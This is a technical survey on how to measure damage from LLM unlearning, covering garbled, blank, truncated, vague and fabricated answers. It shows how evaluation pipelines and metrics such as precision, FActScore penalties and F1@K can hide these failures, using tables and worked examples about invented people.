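A method's main score can improve while its answers become less readable. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2026) add a loss term, CLReg, that pushes the model's internal representations of forget text away from those of retain text. They added CLReg to SimNPO, unlearned TOFU authors from Llama-3.2-3B, and examined the answers to all 400 forget questions at five CLReg strengths.

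| Strength of CLReg | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "clean" text | 0.868 | 0.887 | 0.781 | 0.585 | 0.481 |
| Unique tokens | 0.927 | 0.860 | 0.613 | 0.380 | 0.280 |
| Most frequent 4-gram | 0.056 | 0.076 | 0.228 | 0.474 | 0.618 |
| Refusals | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Overall unlearning score | 0.688 | 0.766 | 0.781 | 0.785 | 0.780 |

The overall score combines forgetting with performance on the retain set. It is highest at strength 1, where the most frequent 4-gram makes up almost half of all 4-grams. Raising the strength from 0.3 to 1 adds only 0.019 to the score but lowers the probability of clean text by 0.302. Tang and Khanna describe their forgetting measure as "blind to output usability", because it rewards any text that doesn't reproduce the forgotten answer, including text that has broken down.

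The detectors also give conflicting results at strength 0.3. The classifier scores the text as slightly cleaner than without CLReg, so a tester who used only the classifier would report an improvement. But both repetition measures show slightly more repetition.

A phrase search found no refusals from any model at any unlearning strength, so none of the lost answers appears to have come with an explanation. The true refusal rate could still be slightly above zero, because the test covered only 400 answers and a phrase search can miss refusals.

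The weaker setting (strength 0.3) looks better on this evidence, and it also made the forgotten answers hardest to restore by further training. But it failed when Tang and Khanna made four unlearning requests in a row on a set of news articles. Between the first request and the fourth, the score for retained knowledge fell from 0.473 to 0.061 at strength 0.3, but only from 0.423 to 0.410 at strength 1. An engineer who expects many requests therefore can't choose a setting by readability alone.

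Tang and Khanna conclude that only answers to forget questions lose coherence. Thirteen measures of general ability, including maths and programming tasks that require writing, support this because none changed by much more than its margin of error. But they did not run the classifier or the repetition measures on questions about the retained authors, so they could have missed a few broken answers about adjacent facts.

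### Damage over successive rounds

Deletion requests usually arrive over time, and a model that still writes well after one round of them may not after ten. ICU-Bench tests this on models that read images as well as text. It contains 1,000 invented medical reports and labour contracts and 100 unlearning requests, each covering seven people. Wang and colleagues graded fluency after every ten requests, shown as one round in the table. MANU removes neurons associated with the target material, and MMUnlearner is a training method for models that read images.

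| Method | Round 1, forget | Round 1, retain | Round 5, forget | Round 5, retain | Round 10, forget | Round 10, retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA with retain loss | 1.455 | 1.496 | 0.997 | 1.299 | 0.128 | 1.040 |
| GA with KL term | 0.471 | 1.990 | 0.218 | 1.799 | 0.743 | 1.716 |
| MANU | 1.600 | 1.703 | 0.131 | 0.027 | 0.101 | 0.135 |
| MMUnlearner | 1.869 | 1.850 | 1.824 | 1.845 | 1.869 | 1.878 |

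With MANU, fluency collapsed on both the forget and retain sets. After 50 requests, its accuracy on image questions about forgotten people was about 24% on both models tested. Its accuracy on retained people was 24% to 26%, so the low figure for forgotten people reflects a broken model rather than successful forgetting. GA with a retain loss did most of its damage on forget questions, although its retain answers also became less fluent. The KL version's answers to forget questions were almost unreadable from the start.

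Models unlearned with MMUnlearner stayed fluent, apart from a dip in round seven, but a model can write fluently even after losing knowledge. Between the first unlearning request and the hundredth, accuracy on text-only questions about retained people fell from 88% to 47% on one model and from 71% to 59% on the other. These questions were multiple-choice, so the results don't show whether the models' written answers became vague or false.

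An average over rounds can hide a poor final score, which anyone running the final model needs to know. The benchmark's summary for 100 requests lists a forget fluency of 0.900 for GA with a retain loss. This matches the mean of the ten rounds in the detailed results, but the last round scored 0.128.

### How pipelines hide blanks

Evaluation software can remove blank answers before anyone counts them. In *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) filter out empty predictions before computing word overlap between the model's answers and reference answers. If the two lists then differ in length, they cut the longer one to match.

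Removing blank answers before averaging raises the average overlap, because a blank would have scored zero. On the retain set, this understates the damage from unlearning. If 40 of 200 answers are blank and the other 160 have an average overlap of 0.60, the average over all 200 is 0.48, but the average without the blanks is 0.60. On the forget set, removing blanks makes the model appear to remember more than it does.

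Cutting the longer list can do further harm. It makes the lists equal in length, but if the software drops a blank answer and keeps its reference, every later answer moves up one place:

| Question about Brandt | Reference | Answer | Reference used after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was she born? | Graz | Graz | Graz |
| When was she born? | 1931 | (no text) | none, answer dropped |
| Where did she study? | Vienna | Vienna | 1931 |
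| What did she discover? | A comet | A comet | Vienna |

The model answered three of the four questions correctly, so its accuracy is 75%. The measured accuracy rises to 100% if the software drops the blank together with its reference, and falls to 33% if it drops only the blank. Liu and colleagues don't say whether they remove the matching references, so their results may contain this error.

Excluding invalid outputs from an accuracy score can hide a model's failure. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues made Mistral-7B unlearn hazardous material by pushing its activations towards a random vector, then asked it to label positive sentences. It labelled 6.1% correctly and 0.7% wrongly. The other 93.2% of its outputs were invalid, meaning neither "positive" nor "negative". Without the invalid outputs, accuracy would have been 89.7% (6.1 out of 6.8), almost the same as the original model's 89.8%. They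 reported the invalid share separately, which makes the failure obvious. Invalid outputs are not necessarily blank or garbled, so a tester would still need to read some of them.

Automatic retries hide blanks too. If a model leaves 20% of its answers blank, independently on each try, and the software tries up to three times, only 0.8% of questions end with a blank. Yao and colleagues suggest detecting nonsense after the model has written it and replacing it with a stock refusal. This may help users, but a tester who sees only the final text will count refusals where the model produced whitespace.

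The remedy is to give every question an identifier, keep a row for each one, and score blanks as zero. The counts of correct, blank and other failed answers should add up to the number of questions asked.

### Ruling out faults in the software

A blank or garbled answer can also come from the software around the model. The saved output usually points to the cause.

| Saved output | Possible fault | Check |
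|---|---|---|
| The model stops at once, with no text | The prompt lacks the marker that opens the model's turn | Compare the prompt, token by token, with the model's official template |
| A good answer, then an invented user message or repetition up to the token limit | The software doesn't recognise the marker that ends the model's turn | Add every end marker in the model's settings to the stop list and rerun |
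| Many tokens but no visible text | The software removes special tokens | Convert the tokens to text again with special tokens kept |
| Garbled text only when several prompts run together | The software pads shorter prompts on the wrong side | Run the same prompts one at a time |
| The token limit is reached with no visible answer | Hidden reasoning has used up the limit | Inspect the reasoning and raise the limit |

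The tester should first run the original model through the same software. If the original also produces blanks, unlearning is not the only cause. Even if it produces none, the template or stop settings could still be at fault, because the unlearned model may come with its own copy of them. The tester should therefore check that both models receive exactly the same prompt tokens and use the same stop list.

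An answer made up only of special tokens still counts as blank, because the user sees nothing, but the tester should record which tokens the model produced. Sixty padding tokens in a row are a sign of collapse, while an immediate stop marker is a very short answer, and the two may need different repairs.

Trying another template can help with the diagnosis, but an answer that reappears doesn't prove that the original template was wrong. Yao and colleagues found that when the forget and retain sets differ in format, for example questions in one and book text in the other, the model can learn to choose its output by format alone. It may then go blank on any question in the forget set's format, including questions about adjacent facts. These blanks are real damage if users write in that format.

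The most direct way to check for an immediate stop is to give the original and unlearned models the same prompt tokens and compare the probability of the stop marker as the first token of the answer. This doesn't require generating any text. If the probability is 0.001 in the original model and 0.9 in the unlearned one, the changed weights caused the blank.

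## Measuring answers that stop early or leave facts out

Unlearning can make the end-of-text marker too likely, which leaves the answer blank if it happens at the first token and cuts the answer short if it happens later. Facts can also be missing because the software stopped the model, or because the model wrote a full-length answer without them. Testers can tell these cases apart by checking the recorded reason the answer ended, its length relative to the original model's answer, and how many of the expected facts it includes.

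| What happened | Reason for ending | Length relative to the original | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software reached its token limit | Token limit | Unreliable | Low, but rises with a higher limit |
| The model ended its answer early | Stop marker | Much shorter | Low |
| The answer looks complete but omits facts | Stop marker | Similar | Low |

### Token limits and length ratios

When an answer reaches the token limit, its full length is unknown. Suppose the original model would write a 400-token biography and the unlearned model would stop after 60 tokens. With a limit of 50 tokens, both answers have the same length. The tester should raise the limit for both models and run them again. A higher limit won't help if an answer has started repeating itself, because that answer is garbled rather than cut off.

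For answers that end with a stop marker, the length ratio is the number of tokens in the unlearned model's answer divided by the number in the original model's answer to the same prompt. The median ratio is a safer summary than the mean. If one answer halves in length and another doubles, their ratios of 0.5 and 2 have a mean of 1.25, which wrongly suggests that answers got longer.

Sampled answers vary in length even without unlearning, so the tester should also compare two runs of the original model. If 5% of answers in the second run are less than half as long as their counterparts in the first, and 30% are after unlearning, the excess is 25 percentage points.

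A short answer may still contain every fact, as with the reply "She mainly writes in English" from a model unlearned with negative preference optimization (NPO). The length ratio therefore only identifies answers that may be missing facts, and the tester has to check which facts they contain.

### Measuring the chance of stopping

The stop-marker comparison for blank answers also works later in an answer. Testers give both models the same prompt followed by the original model's answer, and record the probability of the end-of-text marker after each sentence. If the model has several end markers, they add their probabilities.

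If the chance of stopping is s at every sentence boundary, then

$$\text{expected length} = \frac{1}{s}\ \text{sentences}, \qquad P(\text{passing } n \text{ boundaries}) = (1-s)^n$$

Raising s from 5% to 20% cuts the expected length from 20 sentences to 5. The chance of getting past five boundaries falls from 77% (0.95⁵) to 33% (0.8⁵).

In practice, the chance of stopping differs between boundaries. A rise from 5% to 60% at one of the five boundaries would also lower the chance of passing them all to 33%. The tester should therefore look at each boundary separately, especially those just before a fact that unlearning has weakened. The same calculation gives the probability of the words that state each fact, which helps identify the weakened facts.

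Suppose the original model's biography of Ilse Brandt introduces her as an astronomer and then covers her birth, her studies and her comet:

| Boundary just before | Chance of stopping, original model | Chance of stopping, unlearned model |
|---|---|---|
| Her birth | 1% | 2% |
| Her studies in Vienna | 5% | 6% |
| Her discovery of a comet | 10% | 60% |

The chance of reaching the comet falls from 85% to 37%, almost entirely because of the last boundary. An answer that stops there would also leave out any facts after the comet, even if unlearning had not removed them from the model. If the chance of stopping had risen by a similar amount at every boundary, a general tendency toward shorter answers would be the likelier explanation.

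These calculations assume that the software samples from the model's probabilities. At temperature 0, the model stops only where the end marker is the most likely token, so a rise in the marker's probability from 5% to 20% may not change the answer. The tester can then measure how close the model is to stopping by dividing the probability of the most likely other token by the end marker's and taking the natural logarithm. The model stops when this margin reaches zero. If the other token has a probability of 30%, the margin shrinks from 1.8 to 0.4 as the end marker's probability rises from 5% to 20%.

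The test can also miss early stops when an unlearned model writes different sentences, because the model may stop at points that don't exist in the original text. The tester therefore still needs the length ratios of freely written answers.

### Separating early stopping from omission

An answer can stop early and also omit facts before that point. Making the model continue is one way to separate the two. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less* (Lee, 2026) did this with models that describe images, comparing LLaVA-1.5-7B with four versions that other researchers had trained to mention fewer objects that aren't in the picture. These models had not undergone unlearning, but the method would work on an unlearned model too.

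The further training reduced coverage without necessarily shortening the descriptions. One version, RLAIF-V, averaged 93 words per image, compared with 90 for the original, but named 2.2 kinds of object instead of 3.2. Its coverage of the objects in the images fell from 80.5% to 68.4%, a loss that a length ratio would not have shown.

Lee then lowered the end marker's score at every step, which made three of the versions write more. This recovered only 2% to 9% of their lost coverage. Between 94% and 96% of the added object mentions were of kinds the description had already named. The original model named about half of the missing kinds of object when it described the same image, so many of them were kinds it could name.

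The missing objects also tended to be those the original model mentioned late. The three versions omitted 3% to 7% of the correct objects from the first third of the original's list and 36% to 51% of those from the last third. The longer descriptions show that early stopping doesn't explain most of this pattern, though it would produce a similar one. A tester who finds that an unlearned model drops the later facts in a biography should therefore make it continue before concluding that it produced the end marker too early. If the expected facts return, the model had stopped too soon. The tester should also check the added claims, since a forced continuation may contain fabrications.

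Asking for a complete answer is a less reliable check. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) had five models explain events in motor races from supplied data. When the prompt asked for every fact the data supported, average coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and only two models improved.

### Why precision rewards omission

Precision measures only the claims an answer makes, so leaving out a doubtful claim can raise it. Suppose an answer should contain 12 facts. An answer that states four of them and nothing else has 100% precision and 33% coverage. An answer that states eight of them and makes two false claims has 80% precision and 67% coverage. The first answer has higher precision, although it omits two thirds of the facts.

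Cutting an answer short can raise its precision. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) checked biographies from three systems against Wikipedia and found that claims near the end were less accurate than claims near the beginning. Suppose an answer is expected to cover 12 facts and makes ten claims, of which the first five and three of the last five are true. Its precision is 80% and its coverage is 67%. If the model stops after five claims, precision rises to 100% but coverage falls to 42%.

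In Lee's results, the share of mentioned objects that weren't in the image fell from 14.4% for the original model to 3.4% for RLAIF-V. When Lee made the original model stop early enough to match RLAIF-V's coverage, its share fell to about 7.6%, so early stopping alone reproduced 61% of the improvement. None of the four versions improved significantly on a score that combined precision with coverage.

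Models that have not undergone unlearning also often omit facts. In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026), even the best system left out about a quarter of the facts that clinicians had identified as supporting the answer. In a sample of 50 queries, 99.2% of the facts the models gave agreed with the patient's record. High precision with 75% coverage is therefore not by itself a sign of unlearning damage.

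Some missing facts matter more than others. *Beyond Precision* has a language model rate each expected fact for its relevance to the question and its importance to the topic, then weights coverage by these ratings. If four of the 12 facts have weight 1 and the other eight have weight 0.25, an answer with only the four important facts has a weighted coverage of 67%, compared with 33% unweighted. Weighted coverage suits a test of whether answers give most readers what they need, but it can hide the loss of minor facts, so an unlearning test should report both figures.

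### Length penalties

Some factuality scores try to correct for omission by penalising short answers. The *FActScore* software multiplies precision by a penalty that depends on the number of claims, n. The code, as copied on uithub, uses

$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} e^{\,1-10/n} & n \le 10 \\ 1 & n > 10 \end{cases}$$

An answer with four claims keeps only 22% of its precision, and one with ten or more keeps all of it, so an answer that shrinks from 37 claims to 11 receives no penalty. Users can change the threshold of ten or switch the penalty off, according to the package's documentation on PyPI, a site that distributes Python software.

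The penalty counts false claims as well as true ones, so a model can raise its score by adding fabrications. It also doesn't apply to blanks, because the code leaves answers with no claims out of the average, even though an answer with one true claim scores about 0.0001. The software reports the share of prompts answered, the average number of claims and the score without the penalty, and the tester should publish all three.

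Another approach sets a target number of true claims, K. *VERISCORE* (2024) calculates recall as the number of true claims divided by K, capped at 1, and combines it with precision in an F1 score called F1@K, which is 0 if the answer has no true claims. With a target, evaluators don't need a complete list of expected facts, which *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls infeasible for open-ended text.

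*VERISCORE* sets K to the median number of claims across the answers of all the models under test, which is risky when many of those models have undergone unlearning. If one original model usually makes 12 claims and three unlearned models usually make four, K is four. The following table shows how this choice affects the scores.

| Answer | Precision | *FActScore* with penalty | F1@K, K = 12 | F1@K, K = 4 |
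|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 true claims | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 8 true, 2 false | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| 4 true, 6 false | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.57 |

With K = 4, the answer with only four claims gets a perfect score. *FActScore* has a different fault, because adding six false claims to that answer raises its score from 0.22 to 0.40.

*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) sets K to the number of claims the answer should contain, which is the better choice for an unlearning test. Even then, true statements that are not on the list of expected facts can raise F1@K, whereas coverage counts only the facts on that list.

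### Evidence from unlearned models

Researchers have measured shortening and omission much less directly than gibberish or refusals. Some of the evidence is only examples. *Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) prints replies from a model whose answers had turned into Tolkien pastiche after fine-tuning. Before unlearning, the model gave a rambling answer involving Gandalf when asked what water is. After unlearning, it replied, "Water is a liquid," which is shorter but better. Other replies ended in long strings of exclamation marks, so they were garbled rather than cut off.

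Ko and colleagues provide closer evidence. Besides their overall grades, they had a language model rate answers to adjacent questions from 1 to 5 for completeness and accuracy.

| Method | Completeness before | Completeness after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation misdirection (RMU) | 4.94 | 3.05 | 4.85 | 2.96 |
| Gradient ascent (GA) with KL term | 4.73 | 1.81 | 4.69 | 1.74 |
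| LLMU | 4.73 | 2.46 | 4.69 | 2.45 |
| NPO | 4.73 | 2.48 | 4.69 | 2.93 |

These averages include answers that broke down completely. If every answer with the lowest overall grade also scored 1 for completeness and accuracy, NPO's remaining answers would average about 3.2 for completeness and 3.8 for accuracy, which suggests that many of them were incomplete. RMU's would average about 4.8 for completeness. But NPO's fluency rating fell from 4.75 to 2.69, so some answers may have begun well and then turned into nonsense, and the ratings don't measure how many simply stopped.

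Xu, Zhao and colleagues check retained answers for names and other key entities, but an answer can pass with most of them missing. It counts as retained if its entity coverage is above 0.3 and it doesn't contradict the reference. If each of 12 expected facts has one key entity, an answer with four of those entities passes. On the forget set, an answer that still reveals three of the 12 counts as forgotten, because its coverage is below 0.3.

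Unlearning can also shorten the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. In *R-TOFU*, Yoon, Jeung and No (2025) trained one such model to replace its reasoning about forgotten authors with a single line saying that it didn't know. They found that a similarity score for the whole text can miss omissions. In one example, the first sentence matched the reference exactly and kept the score high, although later steps left out key content. They therefore match each step of the reference with the most similar step in the model's reasoning and average the results. They apply this measure only to the forget set, so it would not detect shorter reasoning about the authors the model should remember.

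## Measuring vague answers

A vague answer is less specific than the original model's but says nothing false. Several other kinds of answer look similar.

| Answer to "Where was Ilse Brandt born?" | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| She was born in Austria. | Vague | True, but broader than the original answer |
| Graz | Correct | Short, but as specific as before |
| Possibly Graz | Correct, with doubt noted | Only the stated confidence is lower |
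| I don't know where she was born. | Refusal | Makes no claim about the place |
| She discovered a comet. | Cut off | True and specific, but leaves out the requested fact |
| She was born in western Austria. | Fabricated | Broad, but false, because Graz is in the south-east |

*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) distinguishes vague claims from hedges by treating a claim as the set of situations in which it is true. The vague answer "Austria" is true in more situations than "Graz", and a refusal rules out nothing. The hedge "possibly Graz" keeps the narrow claim and adds a level of confidence. A tester can mark "Austria" true or false, but the level of confidence is hard to check because readers disagree about what "possibly" means.

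The question also matters. If the user asks for Brandt's country of birth, "Austria" is a complete answer.

### A method that trains vague answers

Xu, Zhao and colleagues designed the ReLearn method to make a model answer vaguely about the forget set. In one test, they asked models to complete a sentence about an invented person, "Sven Eriksson resides at". The original Llama-2-7B gave 77 Frost Street, Stockholm, Sweden. The ReLearn model wrote "a notable location within a prominent European city".

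Models unlearned with gradient ascent (GA) and negative preference optimization (NPO) mostly repeated "at". But when the researchers switched the weights to a less precise number format, both models gave the street and city, while the ReLearn model's answer hardly changed. Across the whole test, this lowered the forgetting score by 9.7% for GA and 18.2% for NPO, and raised it by 1.4% for ReLearn.

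ReLearn uses a language model to rewrite each forget question in four ways, by rephrasing it, adding context, adding typing errors or altering its logic. The model is then instructed to write a vague answer to each version that stays on topic but gives no names, dates, places or e-mail addresses. A language model checks the answers for private information and sends back any that fail. The researchers then train the model being unlearned on these answers in the ordinary way, together with general questions and the retain set, so ReLearn never has to lower an answer's probability directly.

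Vague training answers are not always true. One reply to a question about a fictional woman's e-mail address says that her contact details "are available through official channels", but nothing in the original answer supports this. Testers should fact-check vague statements too.

#### How the scores work

Xu, Zhao and colleagues apply their 0.3 threshold for entity coverage in two of the scores they use. The knowledge retention rate is the share of retain answers that count as retained. The knowledge forgetting rate is the share of forget answers that count as forgotten because their coverage is below 0.3 or they contradict the reference.

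The two vocabulary measures in their linguistic score (LS) are Brunet's index (B), which is lower for varied vocabulary, and Honoré's statistic (H), which is higher for rich vocabulary. Combined with perplexity (PPL), the score simplifies to

$$\text{LS} = \frac{3}{3 + \text{PPL} + B + 1/H}$$

H is usually above 1,000 for readable text, so it has almost no effect. When asked how fans can contact an invented author, the original model gave an e-mail address and a street address, and this answer scores 0.16. ReLearn's vague reply scores 0.05, and a string of repeated "at" scores 0.02. The vague reply scores low because its unusual wording raises its perplexity. The formula does not measure whether an answer contains the requested fact.

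The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B on KnowUnDo. GPT-4o graded fluency and relevance from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Original | NPO with retain loss | ReLearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge forgetting rate | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Linguistic score, forget set | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Fluency, forget set | 4.90 | 1.12 | 4.94 |
| Relevance, forget set | 4.74 | 1.09 | 4.10 |
| Knowledge retention rate | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
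| Fluency, retain set | 4.99 | 3.76 | 4.99 |
| Relevance, retain set | 4.81 | 3.64 | 4.85 |

ReLearn works as intended on the forget set. On the retain set, about a quarter of its answers fail the retention test, compared with 2% for the original model, but its fluency and relevance grades are as good as before. A tester who looked only at those grades would miss this damage.

The retention rate doesn't show how many failures are vague, and some of the damage is probably fabrication. In one retained answer, the ReLearn model named the right literary prize but gave a different reason for the author's nomination. ReLearn's retention rate was 0.98 on TOFU, where the test questions came from the training data, so the KnowUnDo loss may mainly affect questions the model did not train on.

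The relevance grades stay high partly because the judge is instructed that a good answer need not be precise or fully detailed. This instruction suits the forget set, but the paper gives no separate prompt for the retain set. Three volunteers were also lenient, giving ReLearn's answers an average relevance of 4.72 out of 5, although their scale reserved the top mark for comprehensive and precise answers.

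### Is a vague answer a success?

For private data, Xu, Zhao and colleagues consider a vague answer the right result. Such an answer is readable and relevant, and it withholds private details such as an address without depriving users of anything they had a right to know.

Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CUSE*, take a stricter view. They unlearn private facts from models that read images, using a copy of the original model as a teacher. The teacher's instructions for questions about these facts rule out partial answers, softened versions, guesses and denials. When asked the profession of a person the original model called a wildlife biologist, their model apologises and says it can't provide that information. Another method's model answers "wildlife photographer and research assistant", which is the wrong job but reveals the field. They class this answer as a failure to unlearn.

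The main argument against vague answers about private data is that they still disclose part of it. "Austria", "the 1930s" and "astronomer" each reveal little about Brandt, but together they may be enough to identify her. Unlike a refusal, a vague answer also doesn't show the user that the model is withholding something.

*Rethinking Post-Unlearning Behavior of Large Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Yang and Jung, 2025) argues that answers about forgotten people should protect privacy and still be informative. Kim, Yang and Jung noticed that when a model doesn't recognise the person in a photograph, it describes hair, clothing and background instead. Their method, PUBG, combines GA on the private details with training towards such descriptions.

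A test on ten celebrities used the request "Tell me the specific information of this person." None of the unlearned models revealed private details. A judge gave PUBG's answers informativeness scores of 3.4 and 4.0 on two models, close to the original models' 3.3 and 3.8. GA, NPO and refusal tuning scored between 1.0 and 1.6.

This result doesn't settle the dispute over vagueness, because PUBG's answers are specific statements about something else, not vague versions of the private facts. Describing something else works for an open request about a photograph, but a description of someone's hair doesn't answer a question about their profession, and a text-only model has no photograph to describe.

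A vague answer about a retained fact is a loss, though usually a smaller one than a false answer. In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) asked ChatGPT when the economist Mark Bils was born and got 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. All three dates are wrong, but the year is right, so "1958" would have been a better answer. If unlearning has weakened a model's memory of a date, a vague answer may be the most accurate one it can still give.

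### A ladder of acceptable answers

Yona and colleagues grade answers against a list ordered from exact to coarse. For the birthplace of Fiona Lewis, the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex, England. An answer counts as accurate if it matches any rung, and its informativeness depends on the rung:

$$\text{informativeness} = e^{-\lambda (i-1)}$$

Here i is the number of the most specific rung that the answer matches, and λ sets how quickly the credit falls. An answer that matches no rung scores 0. With λ = 0.5, the ladder for Brandt's birthplace would be:

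| Rung | Answer | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Graz | 1.00 |
| 2 | Styria (the state around Graz) | 0.61 |
| 3 | Austria | 0.37 |
| 4 | Europe | 0.22 |

Suppose the original model gave the exact answer to 100 such questions. After unlearning, it gives 60 exact answers, 30 on the third rung and 10 false ones. Its exact accuracy is 60% and its accuracy on any rung is 90%, and the difference is the share of vague answers. Its average informativeness is 0.71.

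To build ladders for 12,452 questions, Yona and colleagues gave a language model short descriptions of each person or place from Wikidata, a public database of facts. In a manual check of 124 questions, all the added answers were true, but 6% of cases contained a trivial answer and 9% had a rung that was not broader than the one before. A trivial answer follows from the question alone, such as "Earth" when someone asks where a person was born. Testers should remove trivial rungs, because otherwise a model gets credit for answers that require no knowledge of the person or place.

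Guessing is harder to rule out. A model that has lost every fact about Ilse Brandt could still guess Austria or Germany from her name. To check for this, the tester can ask about invented people with similar names. If the model answers "Austria" just as often for them, that answer is no evidence that it remembers Brandt.

A general similarity score can't replace the ladder. Yona and colleagues compared answers with the exact reference using BLEURT, a model that scores similarity in meaning. Exact answers averaged 0.83, but true, coarser answers averaged 0.28, barely above the 0.26 for wrong answers.

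Their results also suggest that models seldom give vague answers on their own. With ordinary greedy decoding, about 5% of the answers from PaLM 2-M, a Google model, were coarse but correct, and 50% were wrong. That model had not undergone unlearning, but this suggests that a model with a weakened grasp of a fact is more likely to give a false answer than a vague one, unless training has encouraged vagueness.

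### Measuring the information that remains

Ladder weights are arbitrary, because a step from Graz to Styria loses much less than a step from Austria to Europe. Information theory gives a less arbitrary scale. The information in a true answer is

$$\text{bits} = \log_2 \frac{\text{possibilities before the answer}}{\text{possibilities after it}}$$

If the century is known and all its dates are equally likely, an exact day picks out one of about 36,525 possibilities:

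| True answer | Equally likely alternatives | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Exact day | 36,525 | 15.2 |
| Month and year | 1,200 | 10.2 |
| Year | 100 | 6.6 |
| Decade | 10 | 3.3 |
| Century | 1 | 0 |

If the original model's answer was "1931" and the unlearned model's answer is "the 1930s", the new answer keeps half the information. If the original answer was an exact day, "the 1930s" keeps only 22%. A false date gets no credit, and the tester should count it separately as a fabrication.

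On the forget set, the same number measures disclosure. Singling out one person among eight billion takes about 33 bits, and bits from independent facts add up, so several vague answers can together reveal a lot. Entity coverage can also miss them. "A Scandinavian capital" would probably match none of the entities in Sven Eriksson's address, but it leaves only three cities, and 1.6 more bits would identify Stockholm.

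Measuring how specific a place is requires counts instead of a calendar. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) takes these counts from Wikidata, which listed 12,352,844 people, including 20,313 born in London and 135,340 born in England. "Born in London" therefore carries 9.2 bits of information and "born in England" 6.5. The paper divides these by the 23.6 bits needed to identify one person on the list, which gives scores of 0.39 and 0.28. These figures are rough because Wikidata mostly covers well-known people and the method treats everyone listed as equally likely.

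### Why precision stays high

Suppose the unlearned model writes, "Ilse Brandt was an astronomer, born in Austria in the 1930s. She studied in Vienna and discovered a comet." Every statement is true, so precision is 100%. Coverage falls to 60% because the answer no longer gives the city or year of her birth. Coverage would also be 60% if the model had left out her birth altogether, so only the ladder or the information measure shows that the answer became vaguer rather than shorter.

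Making an answer vaguer can raise its precision. Goren and colleagues have a model split its answer into claims and replace low-confidence claims with broader versions. The table shows how one answer about the Ice Bucket Challenge, a charity campaign, changed as they raised the confidence required for each claim.

| Information kept | Claims supported by evidence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 45% |
| 67% | 65% |
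| 49% | 74% |

In the last version, Oprah "participated in an event" and Beyoncé "joined an online activity". Removing doubtful details made the answer more reliable, but it also removed half the information, a loss that precision does not measure.

Jiang and colleagues likewise raised precision on biographies by training a model to rewrite claims less specifically. At the second-highest confidence level, the model changed "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" to say that he was born on a day that is not a common birthdate. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) warns that such vagueness can make a weak system look trustworthy, and recommends reporting both how much specificity the answers keep and the share of claims that are supported.

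### A rubric for the judge

Ding and colleagues' judge prompt is one of the few in unlearning research that penalizes vagueness. It scores each answer from 0 to 5 for readability, helpfulness and truthfulness. Some unnecessary vagueness can reduce helpfulness to 4 or 3, and an overly vague answer gets 1. Truthfulness is 0 if the answer is entirely fabricated or has no checkable content where the question requires facts.

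These scores mix several failures. An empty, general answer and an invented one can both get 0 for truthfulness, and a helpfulness score of 3 can mean a vague answer, an incomplete one or a reasonable refusal. The prompt also gives 0 for helpfulness to any answer that reveals the target, so it needs to be changed before it is used to score answers about retained facts.

For retained facts, a judge that gives a verdict on each expected fact is more useful. It needs the question, the original model's answer and the ladder.

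| Verdict | Rule | Example, if the fact is "born in 1931" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | As specific as the original answer, however short | "1931" |
| Coarser | True, but on a lower rung | "In the 1930s" |
| Empty | True of almost anyone | "During an eventful period" |
| Missing | Says nothing about the fact | "She was an astronomer" |
| False | Contains a false claim, however broad | "Before the First World War" |

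Coarser and empty verdicts both count as vague, but an empty one earns no credit for information.

Judges are likely to make several kinds of error with this rubric. They may accept a polished generality as a full answer, mark "1931" as vague because it is short, or overlook a false claim because it is broad. They may also reject coarse answers as wrong, which would make vague answers look like fabrications. Jiang and colleagues had to rewrite the grading prompt of SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, to prevent this last error.

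To find out which errors a judge makes, the tester can rewrite correct answers at known levels of specificity and check whether the judge's verdicts match those levels. The tester can also compare the judge's verdicts with human labels on real answers.

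## Measuring fabrication

Software can find a blank answer, but finding a fabrication takes fact-checking. The tester also needs to know what causes the false answers, because each cause needs a different test.

### Three sources of false answers

Engineers may train the model to give invented answers, as in counterfactual tuning. Unlearning may also weaken a fact until another answer, to which the original model already gave some probability, replaces it. Or it may make the model more likely to invent answers in general, even about subjects unrelated to the forget set.

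*Who's Harry Potter?* (2023) is an early example of trained substitution. Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich tried to remove a model's knowledge of the Harry Potter books by replacing names and terms particular to the books with generic ones, then training the model to match its own predictions for the altered text. Gu and colleagues consider this kind of substitution dishonest. They also doubt it would work for a subject as broad as hazardous biology, because it relies on the names and details of a narrow topic.

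*Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say* (Tan, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports a false answer that seems to have competed with the true one. The invented TOFU author Evelyn Desmet was born in Brussels, but after unlearning with a method called ULD, a model gave the birthplace as "London, England". ULD trains a small second model on the forget set and subtracts its scores from the main model's. This makes "Brussels" less likely, but nothing in the method selects "London". Most likely, London was already a strong alternative, like Linz in the Brandt example.

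Suppose an unlearned model says that Ilse Brandt was born in Linz. Three checks help to find the source:

| Possible source | Check | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Trained substitution | Search the training data for the false answer | The data give Linz as her birthplace |
| Rival fact | Ask the original model the same question many times | It sometimes answers "Linz" |
| General habit of inventing | Ask both models questions that nobody could answer | The unlearned model invents more answers |

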